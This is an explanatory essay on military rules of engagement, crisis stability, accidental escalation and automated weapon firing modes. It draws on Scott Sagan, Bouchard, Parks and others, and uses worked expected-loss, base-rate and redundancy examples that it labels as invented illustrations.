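# Rules of engagement, automated military systems and accidental escalation: what Scott Sagan's work shows

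## What do crisis stability, accidental escalation and rules of engagement mean?

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders on when, where, against whom and how armed forces may use force. Governments write them in advance because a ship's captain, a pilot or an air-defence crew deciding whether to fire often has no time to consult a superior. In a crisis between two armed states, a captain who follows these orders correctly, or makes an honest mistake in following them, can start fighting that no leader on either side chose. Automated weapons also depend on decisions made in advance, since someone has to set the firing mode before anyone knows what the weapon will encounter.

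The American political scientist Scott Sagan has written about this risk since 1979, when he published an essay on the US nuclear alert during the Yom Kippur War. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) shows that, after a Harvard doctorate, he worked in 1984–85 as a staff officer in the nuclear and chemical division of the Joint Chiefs' organisation, the central staff of the American armed forces. He has taught at Stanford since 1987. Three of his works matter most here. "Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management" (1985) is about what happens when leaders raise the readiness of nuclear forces. "Rules of Engagement" (1991) is about the orders that set out when and how military units may use force. *The Limits of Safety* (1993) uses the record of American nuclear forces to test normal accidents theory, Charles Perrow's claim that complex, tightly coupled systems will sometimes fail badly however well people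 run them.

### Crisis stability

A crisis is stable when neither side gains by striking first or fears that it must. Fear matters as much as gain because it can lead a state that doesn't want war to fire first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an admiral rates the harm of being struck first at 80, the harm of striking first and enduring any retaliation at 20, and the harm of a crisis that ends quietly at zero. If the other side will attack with probability *p*, the expected harm of waiting is 80*p*, so striking first looks better once *p* exceeds 20/80, or one in four. Now suppose both fleets get better missiles, so that a first strike does more damage and leaves the other side less to retaliate with. The harm of being struck first rises to 90, the harm of striking first falls to 9, and the threshold drops to one in ten. The admiral is no more aggressive than before but needs less evidence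 of an attack before firing seems prudent, and the opposing admiral can make the same calculation.

Nuclear strategists usually judge stability by whether arsenals would survive a first strike. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, quote Thomas Schelling's view that a balance is stable only when neither side can, by striking first, destroy the other's ability to strike back. Missile submarines that an enemy cannot find meet that condition, but surface warships mostly don't, because a single anti-ship missile can put a ship out of the fight. Bouchard (1988), in *Use of Naval Force in Crises*, a dissertation on the US Navy's part in four crises between 1958 and 1973, argued from this vulnerability that stability can hold between two presidents but fail between two captains. The presidents may see no reason to shoot first, while officers within missile range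 of each other see a very good one and may already have the authority to act on it. A ship that moves to a better firing position makes itself safer and the other ship less safe, so both can end up closer to shooting through steps that each took to protect itself.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Escalation*, use a definition from an earlier study by their institution, the RAND Corporation. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one participant considers significant. A government can therefore believe that a conflict has escalated while its opponent believes that nothing significant has happened.

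Imagine two navies watching each other in a disputed strait.

- **Deliberate escalation.** One government orders its frigate to sink a patrol boat, to show that it will fight for the strait.
- **Inadvertent escalation.** The government orders the frigate to jam the radar of a destroyer that has come too close. It regards this as a mild warning. The destroyer's government takes the jamming for the opening of a missile attack and orders its ship to fire.
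- **Accidental escalation.** A technician on the frigate sets a switch wrongly during a test, and a live missile flies into the destroyer. The state did not intend the act at all. Mechanical malfunction, human error and incomplete control over the forces can each produce this.

Escalation is harder to classify when a commander acts within his orders. Bouchard calls this an "unanticipated authorized action", in which the commander complies with written guidance, but national leaders neither ordered the particular act nor foresaw that the guidance would lead to it. He considers decisions that commanders make under standing orders, mission orders and ROE the most important potential source of such actions, and ambiguous orders make them more likely. If a captain fires in this situation, he means to fire, but the state that wrote the rule did not intend the shot. The case therefore belongs with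 accidental escalation, as a failure of control. Bouchard classes it as an "inadvertent" incident, together with accidents proper and plain disobedience, so the literature has both usages.

To avoid inadvertent escalation, a government has to know what its opponent regards as a threshold. Avoiding accidental escalation, as Mazarr and colleagues note, depends less on understanding the enemy than on preventing the accident. But the victim of an accidental strike cannot see whether it was intended. According to Bouchard, good communications between a president and his forces can make this worse, because the other side may assume that he ordered a shot simply because he could have.

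### Why leaders give authority away in advance

Predelegation is authority to use force that subordinates receive in advance and may use without a further order. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017) traces it back to the orders governments gave fleets that would sail out of their reach. For most of history, leaders had little choice but to set out beforehand, in more or less detail, what they expected of a fleet.

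Radio and satellites mostly solved the problem of distance, but the other reasons for delegating authority remain. A ship's crew may have only a minute or two to respond to a low-flying missile, which is not long enough to brief a president. An enemy may also cut communications with the capital or kill the leaders there. Forces that can act only on orders from the capital are then useless when their side most needs them, and an enemy who knows this has a reason to strike the capital first. To that extent, delegation supports crisis stability by making a first strike less rewarding.

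Another reason is that leaders have limited attention. In the four crises Bouchard studied, they directly controlled only selected parts of naval operations, and he warns that the parts leaders pick may not be the most dangerous.

The problem is hardest with nuclear weapons. Political leaders face an "always/never dilemma": they demand that the weapons always work when ordered, even after a surprise attack, and that nobody ever use them by accident or without proper authority. A measure that helps meet one demand often makes the other harder to meet. For example, a coded lock on a warhead stops a rogue officer from using it, but it also stops a loyal officer if the only people with the code are dead. Feaver and Geers add a third demand, civilian control far stricter than conventional weapons require, which makes the problem a trilemma.

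Predelegating authority to use nuclear weapons favours "always". President Eisenhower gave such an authorisation in May 1957, and instructions issued under it allowed the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or his stand-in. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven senior commanders held authority to launch between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. The United States reportedly planned to revoke some or all of that authority in 1976, and the public does not know whether any remains.

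Predelegation weakens "never" because it has to work when every link to the president has gone. The commander must already have everything he needs to issue a valid launch order, with no lock that only Washington can open, so an order he gives without justification looks genuine to everyone below him. The safeguard is his integrity. Feaver and Geers describe the great effort that goes into ensuring it and still consider the risk real. They find the case for predelegation much stronger for defensive weapons, such as nuclear-tipped anti-aircraft missiles, which are useful only for a very short time and would explode mainly over the United States and Canada. An offensive weapon would explode on enemy territory, creating far more pressure to escalate.

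### What rules of engagement contain

Most delegated authority concerns conventional weapons, and governments use ROE to specify when subordinates may use them. The standing rules for US forces, issued by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, start from self-defence. Under them, unit commanders have an inherent right and obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack already under way, while hostile intent means signs that an attack is imminent. A captain who sees such signs may lawfully shoot first.

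It is also the main source of difficulty. An aircraft that flies straight at a ship and ignores the radio may be attacking, or it may be lost or have its radio on the wrong frequency. In *Naval Rules of Engagement*, Hayes (1989) drew on his service as a naval officer and on the use of ROE in the Persian Gulf, and concluded that perceptions, as much as actions, determine when a commander decides to invoke the rules. Holding fire is not a safe default either, because self-defence is an obligation. Every set of rules has to trade false engagements (firing on something that was not attacking) against missed ones.

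Around this core the rules set other limits. Some are geographic: wartime ROE may confine the fighting to one area, or bar attacks across a border except in self-defence. Some concern status. Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, troops may fire on it without waiting for any act or sign of intent. Air-defence units also work under weapons-release levels:

| Level | When a crew may fire |
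|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a direct order |
| Weapons tight | Only at targets that the crew has identified as hostile |
| Weapons free | At any target that the crew has not identified as friendly |

"Tight" allows forces to fire only at aircraft identified as hostile, while "free" allows them to fire at any aircraft not identified as friendly, so they may fire at an unidentified aircraft only under "free".

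Standing peacetime rules apply every day. Commanders receive special ones for sensitive operations, for example near an openly hostile country or during a crisis.

ROE must comply with the law of armed conflict, the international law that governs conduct in war, but they also reflect policy. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020) describes a framework of national policy goals, mission requirements and law. A government can therefore use ROE to forbid what the law allows. For example, ROE may put a missile battery across the border off limits, even if it is a lawful target, because hitting it would widen the war. ROE also differ from a war plan, which describes an operation and takes effect only when someone orders its execution. Standing ROE do not launch an operation, and they already apply, without such an order, to a ship on routine patrol.

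### From a person firing to no person acting

A machine can take over some or all of the decision to fire. In the simplest arrangement for defending a ship against missiles, the radar displays a track and a person fires. With more automation, the system picks the target and prepares the shot, but a person has to approve it. A still more automated system fires unless a person vetoes the shot within a set time. In the most automated mode, the system selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has switched the mode on.

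The big change comes when a system goes from needing an operator's approval to being subject only to a veto. If the operator is confused, distracted or dead, the first kind of system does nothing and the second fires. Navies have long recognized the same difference in how superiors control subordinates. On Bouchard's scale, the tightest arrangement is positive control, in which a superior directs the action. Under control by negation, the subordinate goes ahead unless the superior objects. The loosest arrangement is autonomous delegation, in which the subordinate has no communications and only the written orders to go on. Bouchard observed that leaders with a veto can let an action through without understanding what it involves. An operator watching a screen can do the same, which is usually called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

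Horowitz and colleagues call a system's autonomy supervised if it performs its task under human supervision, and full if it does so for a time without supervision. Either kind of system is an autonomous weapon if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action, even if a supervisor can intervene.

A standing order and an automatic firing mode both set a response before the facts are known. Suppose a rule treats as hostile any aircraft that comes within 20 miles and ignores two warnings. Whoever writes the rule is deciding how to treat an aircraft that has not yet taken off, whether an officer or a computer will apply it. Older military automation often takes this form. Horowitz and colleagues explain that it runs on if-then rules that people wrote by hand, and that armed forces have used such systems for decades, including in nuclear operations.

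An officer and a rule-based system differ when events do not fit the rules. An officer can notice that something is wrong and hold fire, and Bouchard calls knowing when to disregard an inappropriate order the ultimate test of professional judgement. During the 1973 Middle East war, Soviet warships simulated attacks on the American fleet in the Mediterranean. The American commanders knew, or at least presumed, that this was an exercise, and did not shoot. A rule-based system can only follow its rules. Horowitz and colleagues credit such systems with better reliability in predictable settings but expect them to perform poorly in novel ones, which include most crises.

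Software also has some advantages over an officer. People stretch vague orders, and very occasionally they defy clear ones out of frustration or contempt for the chain of command, which software does not feel. But fifty captains will read the same order in somewhat different ways, so a misreading may well stay on one ship, whereas fifty installations of the same program, given the same misleading radar picture, will all make the same mistake.

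## How do rules of engagement decide which mistakes a force will make?

Permissive rules let a crew fire on weaker evidence, which leads to more attacks on targets that pose no threat, while restrictive rules lead to more failures to fire on real threats. Better radar, better training or clearer wording can reduce both kinds of mistake. After those improvements, whoever writes the rules still has to choose how much of each kind to risk. Sagan's "Rules of Engagement" appeared in 1991 in the journal *Security Studies* and in *Avoiding War*, a volume edited by Alexander George.

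Each mistake has a well-known naval example. *Rules of Engagement* (Phillips, 1993), a Canadian officer's thesis for the US Army's law school, describes commanders as looking for the middle ground between the frigate *Stark*, which did not defend itself against an Iraqi missile attack in 1987, and the cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

### How sure must a crew be before it fires?

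The middle ground has a definite location if one is willing to put numbers on the losses. Let *p* be the probability that an approaching aircraft is attacking, Lf the loss from a false engagement and Lm the loss from a missed one. If the crew fires, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × Lf. If it holds fire, the expected loss is *p* × Lm. Firing is the better choice when (1 − *p*) × Lf is smaller than *p* × Lm, which rearranges to:

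*p* > Lf / (Lf + Lm)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the aircraft may be an airliner with 300 people aboard and the ship has a crew of 300. Wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire would each kill 300 people, so the crew should fire once it thinks an attack is more likely than not.

The illustration so far leaves out the war that a mistaken shot might start. Before the 1991 Gulf War began, an Iraqi MiG-25 flew six to ten miles into Saudi Arabia, and American aircraft had locked on and were ready to fire when it turned back. Phillips writes that General Norman Schwarzkopf reminded his operations officer that they did not want to start the war over a single aircraft and should review their rules of engagement carefully. If a false engagement carries a 1% chance of starting a war that kills 100,000 people, it adds 1,000 expected deaths to Lf, bringing it to 1,300, and the threshold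 rises to 1,300/1,600, or 0.81. A crew that is 70% sure should then hold fire, even though it will probably lose the ship by doing so.

Losing a warship can also start a war, because it puts the government under strong pressure to retaliate. If a missed engagement also carries a 1% chance of the same war, the threshold falls back to 0.5. If the chance is 3%, the threshold is 0.28, and the crew should sometimes fire at an aircraft that is probably harmless. The danger of war therefore favors restrictive rules only if firing by mistake is more likely to start the war than a missed engagement is. Nobody can estimate such small chances with confidence, so the formula is more useful for finding where an admiral and a diplomat disagree than for settling the disagreement.

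It also makes two simplifying assumptions. One is that a shot always stops an attacker. If a shot works only half the time, firing saves only half of Lm, and in the version with equal losses and no risk of war the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67. A ship with unreliable missiles has less reason to fire them on doubtful evidence, even though it is in more danger.

A crew can often wait and learn more before deciding whether to fire. On 4 January 1989 two US Navy F-14 fighters met two Libyan MiG-23s over international waters. Hays Parks (1989), writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, explains that the American pilots turned away five times and the Libyans turned back towards them each time, after which the lead pilot decided to fire. Parks was a lawyer in the US Army's legal office who had helped to write rules of engagement for more than a decade. Each turn worked as a test, since a pilot who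 happened to be on the same course would be unlikely to follow five changes of direction. Parks notes that the lead pilot took more care than the rules required, partly because he had the range to do so. A ship facing a low-flying missile may not have time for even one such test.

The F-14s shot down both MiGs, so nobody can find out whether the Libyans would have attacked. Armed forces always learn of a missed engagement, because something gets hit. They also learn of a false engagement if the target was an airliner, but shooting down an unfriendly state's warplane may always look like sound self-defence, even if the pilot had no intention of attacking. So commanders who adjust their rules after each incident will probably see more evidence for loosening them than for tightening them.

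### Why most alarms are false when attackers are rare

The crew still has to estimate *p*, which people do badly by intuition. The probability that a suspicious aircraft is attacking depends on how suspicious it looks and on how common attackers are among all the aircraft the crew will see, and in peacetime they are very rare.

Here is another illustration with invented numbers. Of every 1,000 contacts, 2 are hostile. Under a loose rule, the crew flags 95% of attackers as hostile and, by mistake, 1% of harmless contacts. Under a strict rule it flags only 80% of attackers, but also only 0.1% of harmless contacts. Over 10,000 contacts the results are:

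| | Loose rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers flagged, out of 20 | 19 | 16 |
| Attackers missed | 1 | 4 |
| Harmless contacts flagged, out of 9,980 | about 100 | about 10 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 16% | 62% |

The loose rule detects 95% of attackers and mistakes only 1% of harmless contacts for attackers, but five out of six of its alarms are false because that 1% far outnumbers all the attackers. A much smaller share of the strict rule's alarms are false, but it misses four attackers for every one the loose rule misses.

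If the crew fires at every alarm, moving from the strict rule to the loose one prevents three missed engagements but causes about 90 more false ones. The change is worthwhile only if a missed engagement does at least 30 times as much harm as a false one. Alarms under the strict rule are correct 62% of the time. By the earlier thresholds, that is enough to justify firing when the losses are equal, but not when a false engagement carries the 1% risk of war and the threshold is 81%. In that case the crew should make a radio call or take a closer look, if there is time.

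Now suppose that war has broken out and 100 of every 1,000 contacts are hostile. With the same crew, radar and loose rule, the alarms are now right 91% of the time. This is a good reason to loosen the rules in wartime. It also shows how a force can go wrong in a crisis, when its commanders expect an attack that may not be coming. If a crew thinks one contact in ten is hostile but the true figure is two in a thousand, the crew will treat an alarm as nearly certain when it is very probably false.

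This is why Hayes's emphasis on perceptions matters. He regarded rules of engagement as the mechanism by which forces move from one level of conflict to the next, but an intelligence warning can raise a captain's estimate of *p* above the threshold even when his orders stay the same.

Expectation can lead pilots to misidentify aircraft even at close range. Parks recounts how, in 1939, British Spitfire pilots set out to intercept what they believed were German fighters. False radar returns had turned a report of three aircraft into a report of thirty, which made the pilots more tense. They mistook British Hurricanes for the Messerschmitts they expected and shot them down at close range. No rule permitted them to shoot at their own side, and a stricter definition of a hostile aircraft would hardly have helped, because they were sure the aircraft met it.

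Training can counter this or make it worse. A crew that drills mainly against attackers may go to sea expecting contacts to be hostile. Forces also seem to have had little practice with the rules themselves. Phillips quotes Captain Ashley Roach of the US Navy, who complained in 1983 that forces rarely, if ever, exercised their rules of engagement, and that too few commanders asked in advance for additional or relaxed ones.

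A US Navy exercise in August 1981 provides some evidence on how well signs of hostile intent predict an attack. The Navy held it in the Gulf of Sidra, which Libya claimed as its own waters. According to Parks, carrier fighters made about 30 interceptions of more than 100 Libyan fighters on the first day, and all of the Libyans clearly indicated hostile intent. The Americans had authority to shoot but held their fire, and Parks reports no Libyan attack that day. On the second morning, two Libyan Su-22s fired missiles at two F-14s, which then shot down both Libyan aircraft. At that moment, other American and Libyan fighters were manoeuvring against each other, and a Libyan missile boat with a missile door open was within missile range of an American destroyer. The task force commander could have treated the other Libyan fighters and the boat as hostile, but he held fire. The fighters flew home,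 and the boat shut its missile door and left at high speed.

Well over a hundred aircraft showed what Parks considered hostile intent, and two of them attacked. A captain who fired at every such sign would have started a small war on the first day. But restraint was risky too, because waiting for a hostile act let the Libyans shoot first. The commander's policy looks wise partly because their missiles did not bring down an F-14. Against a better-armed opponent, he might have lost two crews.

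### When the captain and the president weigh different losses

A captain naturally thinks first about his own ship and the aircraft in front of it, while the president also has to think about the risk of war. In the first illustration, which assumes that losing the ship carries no risk of war, the captain's threshold for firing was 0.5 and the president's was 0.81. If the captain is 65% sure that he is under attack, he will fire, but the president, with the same information, would have told him not to, even though neither has miscalculated.

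Bouchard developed a theory of this kind of gap from his study of naval crises. He divides the interactions between two states in a crisis into three levels. National leaders deal with each other at the political level, major military commands at the strategic level, and forces at the scene at the tactical level. Each level has its own sequence of moves and countermoves. While a president exchanges messages with his counterpart, the captains of opposing ships may be locking radar on each other's ships and making sharp turns.

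Bouchard gives three conditions for the levels to separate in this way. Leaders must have delegated control, the crisis must be acute, and the forces of the two sides must be tightly coupled, so that each quickly detects what the other does and reacts to it. Separate levels are not dangerous in themselves, provided that commanders make the choices their leaders would have made. The danger comes when those choices differ, which Bouchard calls decoupling. He lists seven possible causes. The examples here are illustrations:

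- **Problems with communications and information.** An order to pull back arrives an hour late.
- **Impaired decision-making at the political level.** Exhausted leaders fail to settle what they want the fleet to do.
- **A fast-paced tactical environment.** The ships finish the fight before anyone in the capital knows that it has begun.
- **Ambiguous or ambivalent orders.** A captain has to "show resolve" and "avoid provocation" on the same afternoon.
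- **Tactically inappropriate orders.** Leaders station a ship where it makes a good signal but cannot protect itself.
- **Inappropriate guidance in the mechanisms of indirect control.** The standing rules suit a different kind of confrontation.
- **Deliberate unauthorised action.** A commander does what he knows his superiors have forbidden.

Only the last of these involves disobedience. In the others, a commander can do his best to follow orders and still wreck his government's strategy.

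Bouchard uses "indirect control" to mean the ways leaders shape decisions they will not be present to make, including through rules of engagement. In the illustration, a president uses these rules to try to make a captain apply the threshold of 0.81. But a captain cannot easily follow an order to fire only when he is 81% sure. The rules therefore have to express the threshold indirectly, by specifying warnings to give, distances to keep or signs to look for, and these match it only imperfectly.

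Parks describes the US rules of engagement of the late 1970s as close to anarchy. In 1979 the head of the navy, Admiral Thomas Hayward, ordered a study to standardise them, and in 1981 the Joint Chiefs approved a single set of peacetime rules for forces at sea. It combined a basic statement on self-defence with a long list of supplemental measures that a commander could add when he needed to clarify his forces' authority. In 1986 the Joint Chiefs replaced it with a version meant for land and air forces as well. Before an exercise off Libya that year, the commander of the Sixth Fleet chose measures from the list and modified some of them, working out the details with his superiors. *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026), an article on Military.com, describes much the same arrangement today, with commanders adapting standing rules to the mission, the geography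 and the threat.

To show that decoupling has occurred, Bouchard requires evidence that at least one of the seven causes was present and that the commanders' decisions departed from what the political leaders were trying to achieve. An episode from August 1964 shows why both are necessary. After the American destroyer *Maddox* fought three North Vietnamese torpedo boats in the Tonkin Gulf, the commander of the Seventh Fleet immediately ordered it back on patrol. By one account that Bouchard cites, a duty officer in Washington drafted a message with the same instruction on his own initiative and showed it to President Johnson, who approved it at once. The navy had acted before the president decided, and he decided without advice from the head of the navy. Under Bouchard's definition this was still not decoupling, because everybody wanted the same thing. But the president's control of the ship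 depended partly on coincidence, because if he had wanted *Maddox* to stay away, he would have had to cancel an order that the fleet had already given.

The most important gap in the evidence for the theory is that none of the four main crises Bouchard studied ended in war. They therefore cannot show under what conditions a clash between captains grows into a war between states, though he could look for what may have prevented this. His cases give much more support to the claim that leaders can lose control of commanders' decisions than to any estimate of how often this would be disastrous.

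### The quarrel over tight rules

Officers have long pointed out that a diplomat who argues for restraint will not be aboard the ship if restraint turns out to be a mistake. Parks wrote that by 1989, frustration, confusion and distrust over rules of engagement had been building since the Vietnam War among those who had to operate under them. He quotes the former fighter pilot Jack Broughton, who accepted the rules as a necessary evil but objected to any so restrictive that forces took undue losses carrying out their tasks.

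Britain's campaign to retake the Falkland Islands in 1982 shows why governments impose such rules anyway. Admiral Sandy Woodward, who commanded the British task group, feared London might tell him to let the enemy fire first, because the government wanted the world to see Britain as the victim of an attack. Phillips thinks Woodward was right to insist on being able to fire first, but that the government was entitled to refuse him. Even a correct first shot could harm Britain diplomatically, because other countries might not believe it was correct. The formula above omits this harm because it assigns no loss to firing at a real attacker. Including it raises the threshold for firing, and crews bear the extra risk for a policy they may not know about.

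Some restrictions meant to protect civilians protect nobody. In the American air strike on Libya in 1986, a subordinate headquarters worried about civilian casualties and told F-111 crews not to drop their bombs unless all their targeting systems were working. According to Parks, the crews could have bombed accurately without the back-up systems, and the requirement kept several of them from bombing at all. Parks also describes how General Douglas MacArthur refused to allow air support in the battle for Manila in 1945 because he considered bombing too inaccurate and likely to kill civilians. But MacArthur then used heavy artillery, some of it fired at targets nobody was observing, and razed much of the city.

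Parks mainly wants rules of engagement to be shorter, rather than more permissive. He observes that commanders ask for unequivocal guidance on when they may shoot and also for the greatest possible freedom to use their judgement, and he doubts that anyone can give them both. In his view, force is automatically authorised only when an opponent shoots first. Anything short of that requires an assessment of the situation, and no list of signs can replace the judgement of the person at the scene. He therefore recommends that commanders add as little as possible to the national rules, and that they write any additions at the lowest practicable level, in coordination with their superiors.

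His own examples support this only in part. The commander in the Gulf of Sidra was right to use his judgement to be stricter than his rules, but the Spitfire pilots used theirs and killed people on their own side. Judgement is also hard to predict from the capital, which is a serious drawback for a president trying to send a careful signal with forces he cannot supervise. Phillips wants commanders to have as much discretion as possible, but he also values rules because they help different units and services act consistently. Much depends on whether the captain's estimate of the danger is likely to be better than the one built into the rule. The captain can see things the rule's author could not, but he is also frightened, short of time and perhaps expecting an attack, while the author had months to think and was under no threat.

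The quarrel returned in March 2026, during the American war with Iran. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, claimed that American forces were fighting without "stupid" rules of engagement, according to *Is the U.S. Fighting a War Without Rules?* (2026), a notice from the Washington think tank CNAS. Human Rights Watch replied that dismissing the rules in public can sound like making light of the legal limits that protect civilians, according to *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do*.

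Looser rules have some justification in an open war. A shot at an Iranian aircraft can no longer start the war, so the largest item in Lf has shrunk, and far more of the contacts a crew sees are attackers. But a mistaken shot at an airliner or a neutral state's forces could still bring in another country. Without written guidance, a crew must still decide how certain to be before it fires, and each crew will set its own standard.

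Loosening the rules can also change how the other side behaves. Phillips explains that armed forces keep their exact definitions of hostile intent secret because an adversary could exploit them. An attacker who knew that American ships fired at 20 miles could launch from 21. But secrecy means that a harmless pilot doesn't know which manoeuvre will make him a target. Governments try to help him by publishing warnings to aircraft and shipping. The United States reissued its warnings for the Persian Gulf in September 1987, but by Parks's account few airlines changed their routes or made much allowance for them.

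Military pilots learn about the other side's rules mostly from how its forces behave. If they see it start shooting at aircraft that have not fired, they have more reason to expect an attack whenever one of its fighters approaches head-on. That may be enough to meet their own threshold for firing, so a pilot who would have turned away a month earlier may launch a missile. A government that loosens its rules to protect its crews can therefore make them more likely to be shot at. Phillips quotes advice that rules should not make the need for self-defence too obvious to the opponent.

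## Why does Sagan expect accidents in well-run military organisations?

A crew can apply sensible rules of engagement correctly and still prepare to fire at a target that does not exist, because the warning it received was false. The mistake may have started in a distant computer centre, where neither the crew nor the author of the rules could have prevented it, so the whole organisation has to work to prevent such mistakes.

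The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate with Sagan first published as a book in 1995, that states with nuclear weapons have every incentive to take good care of them, and so will do it. Sagan answered that a state's interest in safety doesn't determine what happens on a bomber base, where people follow routines, have their own goals and cannot foresee everything their equipment might do. He had already made this argument at length in *The Limits of Safety*, and he meant it to apply to competent organisations. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes the end of that book, where he denies that incompetence caused the problems he had found and attributes them to "the inherent limits of organizational safety".

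### Two theories about dangerous work

High reliability theory came out of research on organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that do dangerous work with remarkably few accidents. It holds that good design, redundancy, training and learning can make hazardous organisations almost free of accidents. Sagan set out its conditions roughly as follows:

- Leaders put safety first and spend money and time on it.
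- The organisation has backups, so that when one device or person fails another does the job.
- People close to the danger make decisions without waiting for headquarters, and long training in a strong shared culture leads them to choose what headquarters would have chosen.
- The organisation learns from its accidents and near misses.

*High reliability organizations* (2019) adds constant vigilance and the use of simulation to imagine failures that haven't happened yet. The condition about culture gives an optimistic view of predelegation. Bouchard worried that a captain and a president would weigh losses differently, and high reliability theorists expect training and discipline to close that gap.

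Normal accidents theory explains accidents by the properties of the system that people have to run. Perrow, a sociologist, identified two. *Interactive complexity* means that the parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't readily understand. *Tight coupling* means that steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack for interrupting a failure. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can usually wait. Perrow argues that systems with both properties fail badly because a failure spreads in ways nobody foresaw, faster than people can work out what is happening.

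Nuclear forces became more tightly coupled as weapons got faster. Sagan writes that in the bomber era the superpowers had many hours to find out whether a warning was real. Intercontinental missiles cut this to about thirty minutes in the 1960s, and missile submarines off the coasts cut it to less than ten in the 1970s. Some of the coupling is deliberate, since a force that must retaliate promptly cannot have much slack.

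Perrow also thought that complexity and tight coupling require opposite kinds of management. Operators of a complex system need freedom to improvise, because the manual won't cover every failure. In a tightly coupled system they need to follow the drill at once, because improvising takes too long and the effects of a wrong guess spread. An officer in a missile-warning centre has to do both within the same few minutes.

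In both theories, careful management prevents accidents, but they differ on the risk that remains. If high reliability theory is right, backups should make a system safer, and a near miss should lead to changes that prevent a repeat. If Perrow is right, backups will sometimes cause failures themselves, and repairs will address the last accident but leave the system open to others that nobody has thought of. Sagan could therefore test the theories on near misses, even though no American weapon had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion.

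### Interests, blame and silence

Sagan added politics to Perrow's two properties, which don't explain why organisations build such systems or why they learn so little from running them. Some senior people in any large organisation may care most about safety, while others care more about output, the size of their unit or their next promotion. An officer can rationally take a risk for one of these other reasons and still leave the organisation with a result that its leaders would reject.

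In an extreme example from 1992, a programmer at Lithuania's Ignalina nuclear power plant reported a virus in the computer that ran the plant's safety systems. Investigators later concluded that he had planted it himself to earn a bonus for improving safety. Sagan uses the case to show what economic hardship can lead people to do, but it also shows that rewarding safety can create a danger.

The harm done by blame is harder to see. After an accident, leaders have strong reasons to find an operator at fault, because doing so clears them of responsibility and firing the operator usually costs less than changing the procedure. Operators know this and avoid reporting incidents when they can. Suppose a command has 50 near misses a year and its crews report 40 of them. The commander then punishes several crews, and the next year they report 10. The number of near misses hasn't changed, but headquarters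 sees a 75% improvement and has only a quarter as many cases to learn from.

A strong culture can make this worse, although high reliability theory treats it as a safeguard. Sagan argues that intense loyalty encourages people to protect the organisation's reputation and to dismiss outsiders and internal critics. In the mid-1950s, civilian analysts at RAND pointed out that the overseas bases of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American nuclear bombers, were open to a surprise attack. SAC officers resisted, partly because they feared interference and embarrassment before Congress, and the analysts had to go over their heads to senior air force leaders. Sagan also found that, after a serious breach of missile safety rules in October 1962, someone altered the evidence before investigators could report it up the chain of command.

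The loyalty that leads people in a military organisation to hide mistakes from Washington may also make them more careful, so that a sergeant checks a safety catch twice. Sagan shows that military culture can stop an organisation from learning, but he does not show how often it does more harm than good.

### Backups that fail together

Engineers have good reason to like backups. *Fail safe operations failing to be safe*, an Institutional Investor article, quotes Sagan's summary of the reason, which is that even unreliable parts can quickly make the whole much more reliable if they are independent and work in parallel.

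Backups give less protection when their failures are not independent. Suppose a command post has three communication channels, each of which fails once in 100 uses. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or once in a million uses. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that all three share, such as a common power supply. That cause occurs with probability 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or once in 2,000 uses. Separate failures that happen to coincide add less than one in a million to this probability, so the system fails about 500 times as often as it would if all failures were independent.

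A fourth channel with the same power supply would hardly help. If all failures were independent, it would cut the risk a hundredfold, but the shared cause would still bring down every channel once in 2,000 uses. Halving the share of failures with a common cause would halve the risk. Testing the channels one at a time can't identify that 5% share, because each channel would fail once in 100 tests, as expected. In *Limits of safety*, a conference abstract, Sagan names these "common-mode failures" as one of three things that limit the safety of nuclear organisations, along with tight coupling and the parochial interests that hold back learning. More backups also make a system harder to understand, and so make a shared cause harder to spot.

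Backups against missed attacks are different from backups against false alarms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of three independent sensors misses one attack in 100 and gives a false alarm on one day in 100. If any one of them can trigger an alert, the system almost never misses an attack, but it gives a false alert on about three days in 100. If all three must agree, false alerts fall to one day in a million, but the system misses about three attacks in 100. Choosing how many sensors must agree involves the same trade-off as writing rules of engagement.

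*The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, an article Sagan published in 2004, extends the argument from backup machines to people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards on American nuclear sites. Sagan warned that this could increase the danger it was meant to reduce, for three reasons. The first was common-mode error, since each extra guard is another insider who might help a thief. The second was shirking, where people do less because they count on somebody else. The third was overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel protected.

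Shirking can cancel the benefit of a backup altogether. If one inspector working alone catches 90% of faults, two working just as hard would catch 99%. But if each relaxes and catches only 70%, the pair catches 91%, barely more than one inspector working alone. If each catches less than about 68%, the pair does worse than one careful inspector. Overcompensation can also affect policy. In the debate with Waltz, Sagan says that helping new nuclear states make their weapons safer could backfire if it led them to believe it was safe to keep large arsenals on high alert.

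Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, put the three mechanisms into a computer simulation of a simple security system and added guards. In the simulation, common-mode error could make the system less secure, and shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse, but overcompensation did not make extra guards backfire. These results follow from assumptions about guards and don't show whether real guards behave that way.

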